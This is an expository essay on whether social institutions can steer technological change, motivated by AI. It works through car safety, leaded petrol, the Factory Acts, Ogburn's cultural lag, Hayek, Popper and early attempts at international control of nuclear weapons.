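# Can social institutions steer rapid technological change? The historical record and the case of AI

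## What it means to steer technological change

Steering technological change means deliberately altering which technologies people build, how they use them or how fast they arrive. Governments have attempted it since at least the factory laws of the early nineteenth century, with measures ranging from safety rules for machines to treaties on nuclear weapons. Scholars still disagree about how often they succeed. Some hold that competition, or ignorance of what an invention will do, prevents anyone from controlling it. Others point to technologies that states restricted, redirected or absorbed with tolerable harm. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the disagreement urgent, because AI systems have gained new abilities within months, while a major law commonly takes years.

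Attempts to steer technology pass through institutions, meaning lasting sets of rules and the bodies that apply them, such as a legislature, a regulator, a court, a profession, a market or a treaty. In *Economic Performance through Time*, the economist Douglass North (1993) used the word more narrowly, for only the constraints (formal rules, informal norms and the way people enforce them), and treated parties, firms and regulatory bodies as players under those rules. For technology it is more convenient to keep rules and bodies together, since a limit on car exhaust does little if no agency tests exhausts. North also argued that people with bargaining power tend to write formal rules in their own interest. An institution can therefore be quick and competent and still not steer technology where the public would want it to go.

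Holden Karnofsky's 2021 Cold Takes essay, *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, compares the world to a ship. People row when they push science and growth forward wherever these lead, anchor when they try to prevent change, and steer when they look ahead and aim for a better destination. In technology policy, steering usually has a slightly wider meaning that includes timing. A government that holds back a product until someone has tested it is steering, even though it temporarily prevents change.

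### Four tasks, and how the car divides them

An institution that faces a new technology can try to foresee its effects, choose between it and the alternatives, change how fast it arrives, or adapt to it afterwards. Strictly speaking, only choosing and changing the speed are steering. Foresight helps with both but alters nothing by itself, and adaptation takes the technology as given and makes it easier to live with. The borders are not sharp, since a rule about use may guide a technology while it spreads or only limit the damage afterwards. Still, institutions can do one of these tasks without the others, as in the familiar case of the car.

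Road rules are the clearest example of successful adaptation to a technology. Licences, signals and speed limits let large numbers of strangers drive at speed on the same streets, but they leave open whether a town should depend on cars.

Seat belts are adaptation too. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane reports estimates by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that belts, air bags, stronger doors and similar devices saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts alone saved 329,715, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). The devices saved 115 lives in 1960, when a few people wore lap belts, and 27,621 in 2012. The annual number rose fastest between 1984 and 1988, from 4,835 to about 11,300, as American states passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Regulation does not account for the whole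 total, which includes equipment that manufacturers fitted before any standard required it. But the jump in the 1980s is hard to explain without the laws, since the belts were already in the cars.

With leaded petrol, by contrast, institutions heard an accurate warning and allowed the product anyway. From 1922 oil companies added tetraethyl lead to petrol to improve engine performance. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) recounts how the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told a meeting of safety engineers in April 1925 that poisoning would develop slowly and unnoticed, and that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens to the situation". Henderson testified at a federal hearing a month later, but the additive stayed, and by 1950 it was in nearly all petrol, much as he had predicted.

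Responsibility for a city's layout is harder to assign. When builders put houses beyond walking distance of shops and work, residents need cars, and those cars become a reason to build more roads. Planners, lenders and households each make a reasonable decision, and the combined result lasts for generations because buildings do. A city can have orderly traffic, drivers who wear seat belts and clean fuel, and still be impractical to live in without a car.

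There is no single answer to whether institutions "controlled" the car. They adapted well on the road and slowly inside the vehicle, and they ignored a correct forecast about leaded fuel. A verdict on any other technology also needs to judge each aspect separately. Otherwise, opposing sides will each cite accurate evidence, such as seat belts or lead, for opposite conclusions.

### Three speeds

People who say that technology moves too fast may have any of three speeds in mind. The speed of capability is how fast the best available version of a technology improves. The speed of diffusion is how fast a technology spreads into actual use. The speed of institutional response is how fast institutions notice a problem, decide what to do and put the decision into effect.

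Seat belts show that a technology's effects can come decades after its invention. The technology existed by 1960. Federal safety standards date from January 1968, but they applied to new vehicles, so their effect depended on the replacement of old ones. By 1978 the new equipment was saving some 4,000 lives a year, and the figure then stayed near that level for about six years because fewer people wore their belts. Belt use on the road did not reach 86 percent until 2012.

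Most of a technology's social consequences come as its use spreads. Exceptions include very destructive weapons, which matter from the first working copy. For technologies of that kind, the speed to watch is how fast capability improves.

The distinction between capability and diffusion is sharp for AI. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer runs the model on large amounts of text, images or practice tasks, compares its output with a target, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next attempt closer. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers choose the data, the target and the amount of computing, but they learn much of what the finished model can do only by testing it. Some researchers hold that larger models acquire emergent abilities, which nobody could have predicted from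 smaller ones. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Capability here means what frontier models can do under test, and diffusion means what firms, households and governments use them to do, which may be much less.

### The timing condition

The three speeds meet in a simple condition. Steering requires that an institution can recognise a problem, decide on a response and enforce it before the technology becomes too costly to alter. Write R, D and E for the time each of these steps takes, and W for the window between the first recognisable signs of the problem and entrenchment. Then steering needs

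R + D + E < W

Entrenchment is the growth of investments, habits and interests that make a technology hard to change. Other equipment comes to depend on it, workers train for it, and its owners lobby for it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, measured this by a decision's "control cost", which Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain as the cost of applying a remedy once the decision turns out to be mistaken. That cost rises as a technology becomes entrenched, but no particular date marks when this has happened, so anyone who uses the inequality has to say what cost counts as too high. Political scientists describe something similar in politics, where some courses of action become "virtually impossible to reverse" once under way (Pierson 2000).

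Economists have long been familiar with the left-hand side of the inequality. *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes Milton Friedman's objection to governments that try to smooth out booms and slumps: there is a lag between the need for action and its recognition, another between recognition and action, and a third before the action has effects. Friedman's first lag begins when the need arises, but R begins later, with the first signs that somebody could recognise, because no institution can respond before then.

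The condition can be applied roughly to leaded petrol. There were signs of harm in the 1920s. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022) describes a cluster of poisonings among workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, in which 80 percent of those affected had convulsions and five died. Production paused only briefly. Counting from Henderson's speech in 1925 to near-universal use in 1950, W was about 25 years. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mandated the removal of lead from 1975, so recognition and decision took about 50 years. On these figures the condition failed by a wide margin, because institutions were slow rather than because the window was short.

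The same history can lead to a different diagnosis, depending on which sign of harm we choose. Mielke points out that before the 1940s nobody could measure lead in quantities small enough to trace its effects on the wider population. If the relevant sign is chronic harm to children rather than the deaths of refinery workers, the clock starts much later and W shrinks to very little.

R also depends on how much proof an institution requires before it acknowledges a problem. When the EPA first proposed a health-based limit on lead in petrol, in February 1972, it read the Clean Air Act as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* reports that few published studies then backed the proposal and that few scientists would support it in public. A stricter standard of proof would have lengthened R without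 any change in the science. R is thus partly a choice, though a lower standard leads to more false alarms.

The condition can fail in three ways, which some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a product shows signs of trouble 5 years after launch and becomes entrenched after 20, and the institution needs 10 years to respond. The window is 15 years, so the institution can respond in time. If the product spreads faster and becomes entrenched after 12 years, the window shrinks to 7 years and the institution is too late because the technology is fast. If the product is unchanged but the institution needs 18 years, the institution is too late because it is slow. If the harm is a disease that takes 14 years to show, the window is 6 years, and the institution is too late although neither it nor the product has changed.

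The right remedy depends on the cause. Where a technology is fast, institutions can limit how quickly it spreads or require designs that remain easy to undo. Where institutions are slow, legislators can grant agencies powers in advance so that they don't have to wait for a new law. Where signs of harm come late, money is best spent on testing and monitoring. The wrong remedy may achieve nothing. Passing laws faster doesn't help if nobody can detect the harm, and more research would have done little where a regulator already knew of the harm and would not act. The causes also interact, because a product that spreads quickly reaches more people sooner, so both the signs of harm and the entrenchment may come earlier.

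Two well-known ideas fit this scheme. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to change before anyone knows its effects and hard to change afterwards, which means the window is close to zero. The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law meant to govern it. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, proposes that developers and officials work together from the start, testing and revising as they go, and rejects the usual choice between slowing technology and hurrying government. This would shorten R in the inequality, since officials would see problems when developers do. The proposal depends on developers sharing what they know, even when doing so is bad for business.

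Meeting the condition does not guarantee good steering. Macmillan's *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?*, from an economics textbook, contrasts a car, which turns almost at once, with a ship, which turns long after the pilot moves the rudder. A novice pilot sees no response, steers harder, and then overcorrects the other way. A hasty ban can be the same kind of mistake. The inequality also leaves out power. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) separates the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and actors with the power to intervene. The last of these needs its own argument, because an institution may have years to act but no authority over the firms or foreign states building the technology.

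### What would count as evidence

A bad outcome is weak evidence that institutions could not have prevented it. They may never have tried, may have used a measure that was too weak, or may have seen the harm and accepted it for the sake of something else. In the case of leaded petrol, officials heard the objection at a hearing and let production continue. The decades of poisoning that followed are evidence about that decision, but they provide little evidence about whether a different one would have held.

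To show that steering worked, one must identify a deliberate decision, a difference between what happened and what would otherwise have happened, and some reason to credit the decision with that difference. The difference is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened. Successful prevention is especially hard to detect because it leaves no casualties to count.

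Kahane's paper shows how investigators can build the missing comparison by estimating how many people would have died without safety devices. Using earlier studies of similar cars with and without each device, NHTSA started from 381 belted drivers who died in frontal crashes in cars with air bags. It estimated that there would have been 510 deaths without air bags, 879 without air bags or belts, and 1,000 if the cars had also had the rigid steering columns of 1960. Applied to the whole country, the method gives 49,214 deaths of vehicle occupants in 2012, compared with the 21,696 that occurred. The model holds the amount and manner of driving fixed, so it would overstate the benefit if safer cars led people to drive more recklessly. Even so, it is far better than comparing death tolls across the years, which would show only a modest fall from 28,183 in 1960 to 21,696 in 2012 and miss most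 of the devices' effect.

Countries can also be compared. According to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a statement by the United Nations Environment Programme, most high-income countries had banned leaded petrol by the 1980s, yet 117 countries still used it in 2002 and Algeria stopped only in July 2021. Countries made different decisions about the same additive and used it for different lengths of time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the technology's course was independent of those decisions. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bans, because rich countries had also begun to require catalytic converters, devices that clean exhaust and that lead destroys, so their car makers needed unleaded fuel anyway. Mielke treats the converters as the reason for the American change, whereas Angrand and colleagues give equal weight to the discovery that lead was poisoning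 children.

Results need to be assessed as carefully as causes, because a rule can work exactly as written without reducing the problem. Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than 90 percent between 1976 and 1995, closely following the fall of lead in petrol, but bans on lead in house paint and plumbing probably contributed. Angrand and colleagues also found places where blood lead did not track the lead content of petrol. In Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 while the lead content of petrol stayed the same. In Mumbai, the lead content halved between 1985 and 1995, but drivers burned about twice as much petrol and blood lead hardly changed.

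Repeated failures of serious attempts to steer technologies would be evidence against steerability. An attempt is serious if institutions act in time, with real powers and a workable alternative. It fails if the technology still takes much the same course in countries with different rules. Several such failures would make it reasonable to conclude that something other than institutional choice was determining the course of technology. One or two would not be enough, and neither would cases in which institutions talked but did not act.

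Judgements about steering also depend on how demanding the test is. Karnofsky judged that the track record of steering "looks unimpressive", and he could find few if any cases of people successfully anticipating a particular development more than 10 or 20 years away and intervening on it. Leaded petrol fails that test because Henderson's warning changed nothing. It passes the easier test of whether a deliberate decision can remove an entrenched technology, though 99 years passed between the first sale and the last, and the additive was a small part of the car and had a readily available substitute.

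## Industrial change and the first theories of institutional lag, 1802–1957

### The Factory Acts

Britain began to regulate its factories about fifty years into the Industrial Revolution, and for the next thirty years the rules had very little effect. Early cotton mills relied heavily on pauper apprentices, often children under ten whom the Poor Law authorities had sent far from their home parishes. UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation* puts their number at about 20,000 in 1800. The *Factory Act 1802* limited apprentices to twelve hours' work a day, not counting meals, and ended their night work by mid-1804. It also required mill owners to clothe them, whitewash the rooms twice a year and provide some schooling.

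Parliament relied on local gentlemen to enforce the Act. The magistrates of each county were to appoint two visitors a year, normally a magistrate and a clergyman with no connection to the mills, who could enter a mill and report on it in writing. The Act gave them no salary and set fines of £2 to £5 per offence. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, a House of Lords committee found in 1819 that appointments had declined, visitors rarely reported, and owners increasingly failed to register their mills. Sir Robert Peel, the Act's chief promoter, was one of the few who still registered. Innes nevertheless thinks the Act mattered, because later campaigners could argue that Parliament had already accepted responsibility for factory conditions and only had to decide how far to go.

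In the *Factories Act 1833*, Parliament blamed the earlier failure partly on the lack of officers "whose special Duty it was to enforce" the rules. The Act banned the employment of children under nine in most textile mills and limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day and forty-eight a week. Anyone under eighteen could work at most twelve hours a day, and not at night. The limit for children took effect in stages over thirty months, starting with the youngest, so owners had time to find other workers.

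The main innovation was a staff of four inspectors. They could enter a mill whenever it was running, question people under oath, issue binding regulations, and convict offenders themselves and fine them up to £20. They had to report to the government at least twice a year and meet regularly to keep their rules consistent. Four men could not watch every textile mill in the United Kingdom, but ministers learned from their reports where the law was failing, which they had rarely learned from the unpaid visitors.

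Historians still dispute how much this achieved. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli, cited in *Factory Acts*, argued that shorter hours and the cost of schooling amounted to an implicit tax on child labour, which should have led mills to employ fewer children. But England had no national register of births until 1837, and surgeons judged children's ages by strength and appearance. A child who passed for thirteen could still work twelve hours a day. One inspector, whose report is reproduced by The Peel Web, found that most mills observed the main provisions, that many others needed prosecuting, and that little would improve until Parliament corrected the law. The historian A. E. Peacock argued in 1984 that prosecutions under the Acts had been successful, and Bartrip disputed his argument in *Success or failure?* (1985).

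The Ten Hours Act of 1847, which had inspectors to enforce it, limited women and young persons in the mills to ten hours a day and 58 a week from May 1848 (Gash 1973, *The Ten Hours Act and its Supporters*). But it did not specify when in the day they should work those hours. According to a former inspector quoted in Spartacus Educational's *1850 Factory Act*, it could be any time between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night. Owners therefore brought these workers in and out in relays and kept the machines running for the full fifteen hours, so an inspector could hardly establish how long any one person had worked.

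In 1850 Parliament fixed the working day between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals, which made it ten and a half hours rather than ten. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, the new hours did not apply to children, so owners could use relays of children to help the men after the women had gone home. Harrison, in *Ten Hours Act*, dates the end of that practice to 1853. On the timing condition, mill owners found gaps in the law faster than Parliament closed them, so enforcement came six years after the 1847 decision.

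### Polanyi on the rate of change

In *The Great Transformation*, the economic historian Karl Polanyi (1944) thought that nineteenth-century historians had misunderstood the purpose of a much older attempt to restrain economic change. They had judged it a failure because people evaded the law for years.

From the 1490s at the latest, English landlords hedged in open fields and common land, and many turned ploughland into sheep pasture. Enclosure made economic sense because enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as unenclosed land, and wool supplied a growing cloth industry. But sheep need few workers, and conversion to pasture destroyed houses and whole villages. The Crown resisted for about a century and a half with repeated laws against depopulation. Landlords got around them by packing juries with their own servants, or by driving a single furrow across a pasture so that it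 counted as ploughed. Enclosure went ahead, and later historians concluded that the laws had been futile.

Polanyi replied that a measure can fail to stop a trend and still succeed in slowing it. "The rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction", he wrote, and governments often have more power over the rate. The harm depended on how fast people lost their livelihoods compared with how fast they could find others. Suppose that enclosure displaces 1,000 families in a county where the new weaving trade can absorb 100 families a year. If the displacement is spread over ten years, nobody is out of work for long. If it takes two years, 800 families are destitute at the end, and the last of them wait eight more years for work. In both cases, the same number of families are displaced and the eventual pattern of farming is the same.

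Polanyi also held that economists cannot assume such losses will even out in the long run where markets for labour and goods are undeveloped, because the losses may ruin people, or the land itself, before any compensating gain arrives. He pointed to Spain, where too many sheep eroded soil that never recovered.

His reasoning about rates is sound, I think most readers would grant, but his history is weaker.

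Polanyi conceded that the laws against enclosure never seem to have seriously obstructed it, yet he credited the Crown with slowing it enough to save the country. Both claims can be true only if the Crown's other measures, such as relief for the displaced, accounted for most of the slowing, and he did not estimate how fast enclosure would have gone without them. In a foreword to the 2001 edition of Polanyi's book, the economist Joseph Stiglitz applied the argument to Russia in the 1990s, where reformers introduced markets before the legal institutions that markets need, and the economy shrank by almost half. Nobody can observe how the economy would have fared under slower reform, either.

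### Ogburn's cultural lag

Polanyi compared two rates without measuring either. The American sociologist William Ogburn had already tried to measure the gap in years. His interest grew out of laws like the Factory Acts. *Sociology and Scientism* recounts that he earned his doctorate in 1911 with a statistical study of child labour legislation and introduced the phrase "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922).

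Ogburn divided a society's culture into material things, such as machines and houses, and the adaptive culture, meaning the customs and laws by which people adjust to those things. When the material things change first, the old customs and laws persist for a time although they no longer fit, and this interval is the lag. To measure a lag, he described the old conditions and the rules that suited them, then the new conditions and the new rules, and dated the change in conditions and the change in rules.

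His main case was industrial accidents in the United States. When people worked with hand tools, accidents were few, and the common law of negligence handled them tolerably well: an injured person sued whoever was at fault. Powered machinery made accidents common, while the courts developed defences that protected employers. A worker could not recover damages if his injury came from the ordinary risks of the job, if his own carelessness had contributed to it, or if a fellow worker had caused it. An American court first applied the fellow-worker rule in 1841.

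The better adjustment was workmen's compensation, under which an injured worker receives a set payment without having to prove fault in court. Its arrival was easy to date because no general state law was in force before 1910, but 22 states had one by 1915 and 42 by 1921. Ogburn took 1915 as the end of the lag.

The start of the lag was harder to date because nobody had counted accidents in the early factories, so Ogburn estimated them from later figures. About 3.5 million men had industrial jobs in 1870, and figures for 1913 implied roughly one death a year per thousand such workers. At that rate, 3,500 would have died in 1870. The ratio of injuries to deaths in later statistics implied about 100,000 injuries that disabled someone for four weeks or more. Even half as many would have justified compensation, so he placed the start between 1850 and 1870 and concluded that the lag had lasted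 about half a century.

Ogburn also had to show that the law was poorly suited to industrial conditions during the lag. Legislatures had weakened some of the employers' defences, but workers received no compensation in 44 percent of the 902 accidents that New York's labour department investigated. Compensation laws then made accidents a cost of production, which gave employers a reason to prevent them. Accidents in a group of iron and steel plants became about half as frequent between 1912 and 1917, though Ogburn acknowledged that the laws were not the only cause.

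The length of the lag depends on the starting date, which Ogburn set at 1850–70. Germany introduced workmen's compensation in 1884, and before then American legislators had no working model to copy. Counting from 1884 instead shortens the lag to about thirty years. Those thirty years reflect worse on American institutions, since a remedy was available and other countries were adopting it. Ogburn's explanation was partly political. The workers who needed the change were one class, but representatives of the whole society had to make it. He also mentioned more ordinary obstacles, such as state legislatures that met only every two years.

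### What counts as catching up

Critics have objected that calling an institution late presupposes that we know how it should have adjusted. Briggle and Mitcham argue in *Cultural Lag* that catching up requires decisions about what a good life and a good society are, so it is not a technical matter. Osborne goes further in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, arguing that the hypothesis assumes progress and cannot be measured or falsified. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the concept became popular because it let social scientists look impartial while they took sides.

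Ogburn anticipated part of this. He wrote that adjustment is a matter of degree, that no law is ideal, and that a proposed reform does not prove a lag exists, since the reform may be bad. On this view, he only needed to compare compensation laws with the lawsuits they replaced. A sympathetic account, *William Fielding Ogburn*, describes a lag as a temporary imbalance that sets off new adjustments, with new lags appearing as old ones close. This description does not require a final, correct state of society. Brinkman and Brinkman defend the concept as a way to study institutional adjustment, which mainstream economics leaves out.

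The reply works for industrial accidents, because almost everyone agrees that a disabled worker should not have to wait years for an uncertain payment. It works less well for some of Ogburn's other examples, such as his suggestion that American labour unions lagged because they organised by craft rather than by industry. Only someone who wants stronger unions would call this a lag. The broader term "institutional lag" likewise needs a stated problem and a stated standard for an effective response.

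Ogburn's framework also leaves little room for steering. He thought it hardly possible to stop or greatly change "the march of material progress", so the task was to adjust sooner. He allowed that a society could in principle prepare before a material change arrived, though this would require a great deal of planning and prediction. He had a chance to try this kind of preparation fifteen years later.

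### The forecast of 1937

By the 1930s, people commonly complained that invention had outrun social adjustment. In 1937 the British economist Josiah Stamp wrote that people took too little interest in the "arrangement and absorption of the things discovered" (quoted in *Innovation Without the Word*, 2013). That year the National Resources Committee, a planning body in Franklin Roosevelt's administration, published *Technological Trends and National Policy*. Ogburn chaired the subcommittee that prepared it.

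The method followed from his view of lag. Inventions usually take decades to go from first working versions to wide use, so a government can begin forecasting the next ten or twenty years by looking at what already exists. Specialists surveyed nine fields, including agriculture, transport, communications and power, and other contributors examined unemployment, resistance to new inventions and the record of earlier predictions. The committee then identified thirteen inventions that might soon have large social effects, and recommended that government study such effects permanently.

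Several of the thirteen became important: television, plastics, synthetic rubber, artificial fibres, air conditioning and the mechanical cotton picker. Others, such as aircraft that could climb and land steeply and crops grown in trays of liquid, had much less effect than expected. The forecasters were better at recognising a promising device than at judging how many people would want it.

The most instructive of the successful forecasts in *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937) concerned the cotton picker. The report warned that the machine could put large numbers of southern farm workers out of a job, and asked whether they would move to northern cities. Machines took over most of the harvest in the 1950s and 1960s, and millions of Black southerners moved away between 1940 and 1970, though for other reasons as well. The warning came early enough to act on, but the federal government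 made no serious preparation for the migration. In 1943 Congress had abolished the National Resources Planning Board, the successor to the committee that produced the report.

The report missed nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, jet engines and electronic computers. Radar and the jet engine were already under development, but largely in secret. Alexander Fleming had published his observations on penicillin in 1929, but medicine was not among the nine fields the report covered. A wider survey with access to military work might therefore have included some of these technologies, but no survey of existing inventions could have included nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered only in December 1938.

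### Hayek and the planner's knowledge

Forecasts of this kind were made when many people expected governments to plan whole economies. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could know enough to do this well.

Hayek observed that good economic decisions depend on both scientific knowledge and local facts, such as which ship is sailing half empty or which machine is standing idle. These facts are scattered among millions of people and change constantly, and most of them disappear when officials compile statistics. A central authority therefore cannot collect them in time to use them. He concluded that the people on the spot should decide, with prices to coordinate them. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere economise on it without needing to know why.

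Applied to technology, the argument counts against a ministry choosing which machines a whole country will build, but much less against limits on how anyone may use them. A factory inspector had to know how long a child had worked, but not how to run a mill. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that governments could restrict working hours and prohibit certain poisons without undermining competition. He also recognised that prices do not reflect harms to people outside the transaction, such as those from factory smoke. The price of leaded petrol likewise did not reflect its harm to other people's children.

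Rule-makers face a milder version of the problem, because a uniform rule costs some firms far more than others. The Act of 1833, for example, let water mills make up time lost to droughts and floods by running up to three hours longer a week. Such exceptions draw on local knowledge, but owners can also exploit them.

### Popper and the unpredictability of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked planning from another side. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief that social science can discover laws of history and so predict where society is going. The preface sets out a short argument:

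1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is based on the fact that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. For example, anyone who could have explained nuclear fission to the committee in 1937 would already have discovered it.

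If the premises hold, they rule out any plan that depends on knowing what a society will look like after several more discoveries. But Popper said they do not rule out every social prediction. They apply only so far as events depend on new knowledge, and much of the near future depends on the spread of existing inventions, which is why the cotton picker was predictable. It is also possible to estimate roughly how quickly a field is advancing without knowing what people will discover, although Popper warned that a trend is not a law and may end when the conditions behind it change.

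Popper also distinguished prophecy from conditional prediction. Forecasting a typhoon is prophecy, while saying how to build a shelter that will withstand one is conditional prediction. Steering technological change mostly requires conditional predictions. A legislator who wants fewer accidents has to estimate what a particular rule will do, and can check the estimate afterwards.

On this basis Popper defended what he called piecemeal social engineering. A reformer should make limited changes, compare the results with what he expected, look for unwanted side effects and correct them. If a government changes everything at once, it cannot tell which measure caused which result. It is also likely to silence the critics who would have pointed out its mistakes. Popper came close to Hayek when he remarked that a planner can centralise power but not the knowledge scattered among many minds. Later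 writers on technology turned this trial and error into a rule for design.

Popper's argument therefore supports a good deal of steering, and the Factory Acts fit it well. Unpaid visitors achieved little, so Parliament appointed inspectors. Owners then used relays to evade the ten-hour limit, so Parliament fixed the hours of the working day. The legislators of 1802 did not need to foresee the mills of 1853, because later Parliaments could correct the law as problems appeared.

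Piecemeal reform of the mills took half a century, however, and the apprentices of 1802 had grown old or died before it finished. It worked because mills in 1833 were still recognisably the same kind of place as in 1802, and because inspectors could see the harm by walking in. Where a harm stays hidden for decades, as with lead, or the technology changes before the results of the last rule are known, piecemeal reformers may be correcting a problem that no longer exists. Polanyi's answer would be to slow the change until correction can keep up, and people can try that reform, too, on a small scale first.

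## International control of nuclear weapons, 1939–1970

Parliament could correct its factory laws because their failures were visible and left time for another attempt. Several physicists believed that nuclear weapons would not allow such trial and error, so they tried to arrange controls before anyone had built a bomb. The remaining problem was getting rivals to agree on a response.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

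In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that an atomic nucleus struck by one neutron might release two. Each could strike another nucleus, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought the reaction would not work and that secrecy was alien to science. Szilard had foreseen this, writing that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

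Szilard learned of fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in January 1939. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing if fission released neutrons. Joliot's group found that it did, and published the result in March. Szilard and his allies then proposed a fuller scheme. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Several American laboratories agreed, as did two prominent British physicists. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

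Joliot refused in early April. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as he knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia University. If someone broke it, his group could lose the credit and the money for further work. He had also seen a press release that mistakenly credited Americans with his result. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes his refusal to a letter published in an American journal, the *Physical Review*, which had received the letter before all the Americans had joined the pact. On both accounts, Joliot had little reason to stay silent if he expected others to publish.

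Later that month his group estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Secrecy worked better in June 1940, when German troops were overrunning France. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which circulated the sensitive ones privately. Columbia had already withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. But the secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American work on fission had disappeared from the journals and wrote to Stalin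 to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

### The Franck Report

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, considered what would happen after the war. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and eight to ten to draw level. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, had also estimated four years in 1944. General Leslie Groves, the project's head, thought Soviet industry was far too backward to build a bomb that soon. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

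The Chicago group opposed a surprise attack on Japan whether or not an international agreement on nuclear weapons was possible. If an agreement was possible, the group argued, a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed to reach it, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb to United Nations representatives on a desert or barren island. If no agreement was possible, any early display would start an arms race sooner, so the United States should keep the bomb secret and extend its lead. Even then, the group acknowledged, the United States might have to reveal the bomb because Congress could refuse to fund a weapon that nobody had seen.

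President Truman's advisory committee reaffirmed on 21 June that it saw no alternative to using the bomb, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report* article. Its scientific advisers had recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China beforehand (*Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons*, 1945), but could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war.

The Franck Report also outlined two methods of control. An international board could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could make explosives, which would also rule out nuclear power. Or it could allow unlimited production and track every pound of uranium, which would require much more trust.

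### What an international authority would have owned

In 1946 the State Department asked a group of consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, for a detailed plan. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* starts from the premise that inspection cannot work while nations run their own dangerous plants. An inspector would have to judge whether a lawful operation served an unlawful purpose, which is much harder than discovering an operation that is banned.

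The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own everything needed to make explosives: uranium and thorium mines, refineries, and the plants that produce plutonium or separate the fissionable part of uranium. Any mine run by someone else would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. Nations could run small research reactors, and later power reactors, under licence and with leased fuel. The Authority would do its own research, including on explosives, so that nobody would know more about the dangers than it did. It would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others could respond by seizing those on theirs.

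The plan's distinction between safe and dangerous reactors was less secure than it looked, because it relied on "denaturing" the leased fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is impossible, although experts believed in it at the time.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added punishments that no great power could veto. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946) he reasoned that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, so there would be no time for long debate. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

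Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse order. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. In December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further.

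### Why the plan failed

Baruch treated his clause removing the veto on sanctions as the central issue, but it was probably the easiest to give up. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe consider it almost worthless strategically, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, with or without a vote.

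The order of disarmament was a harder problem. Baruch wanted a survey of uranium deposits first, so the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and their scientific progress, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Gromyko wanted the bombs destroyed first, so the Americans would have given them up without knowing whether the Soviets were secretly building any. Oppenheimer's group had left most of the schedule to negotiation, reasoning that it affected whether nations would accept the plan rather than whether the plan would work (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*), but in practice the plan could not work until nations accepted it.

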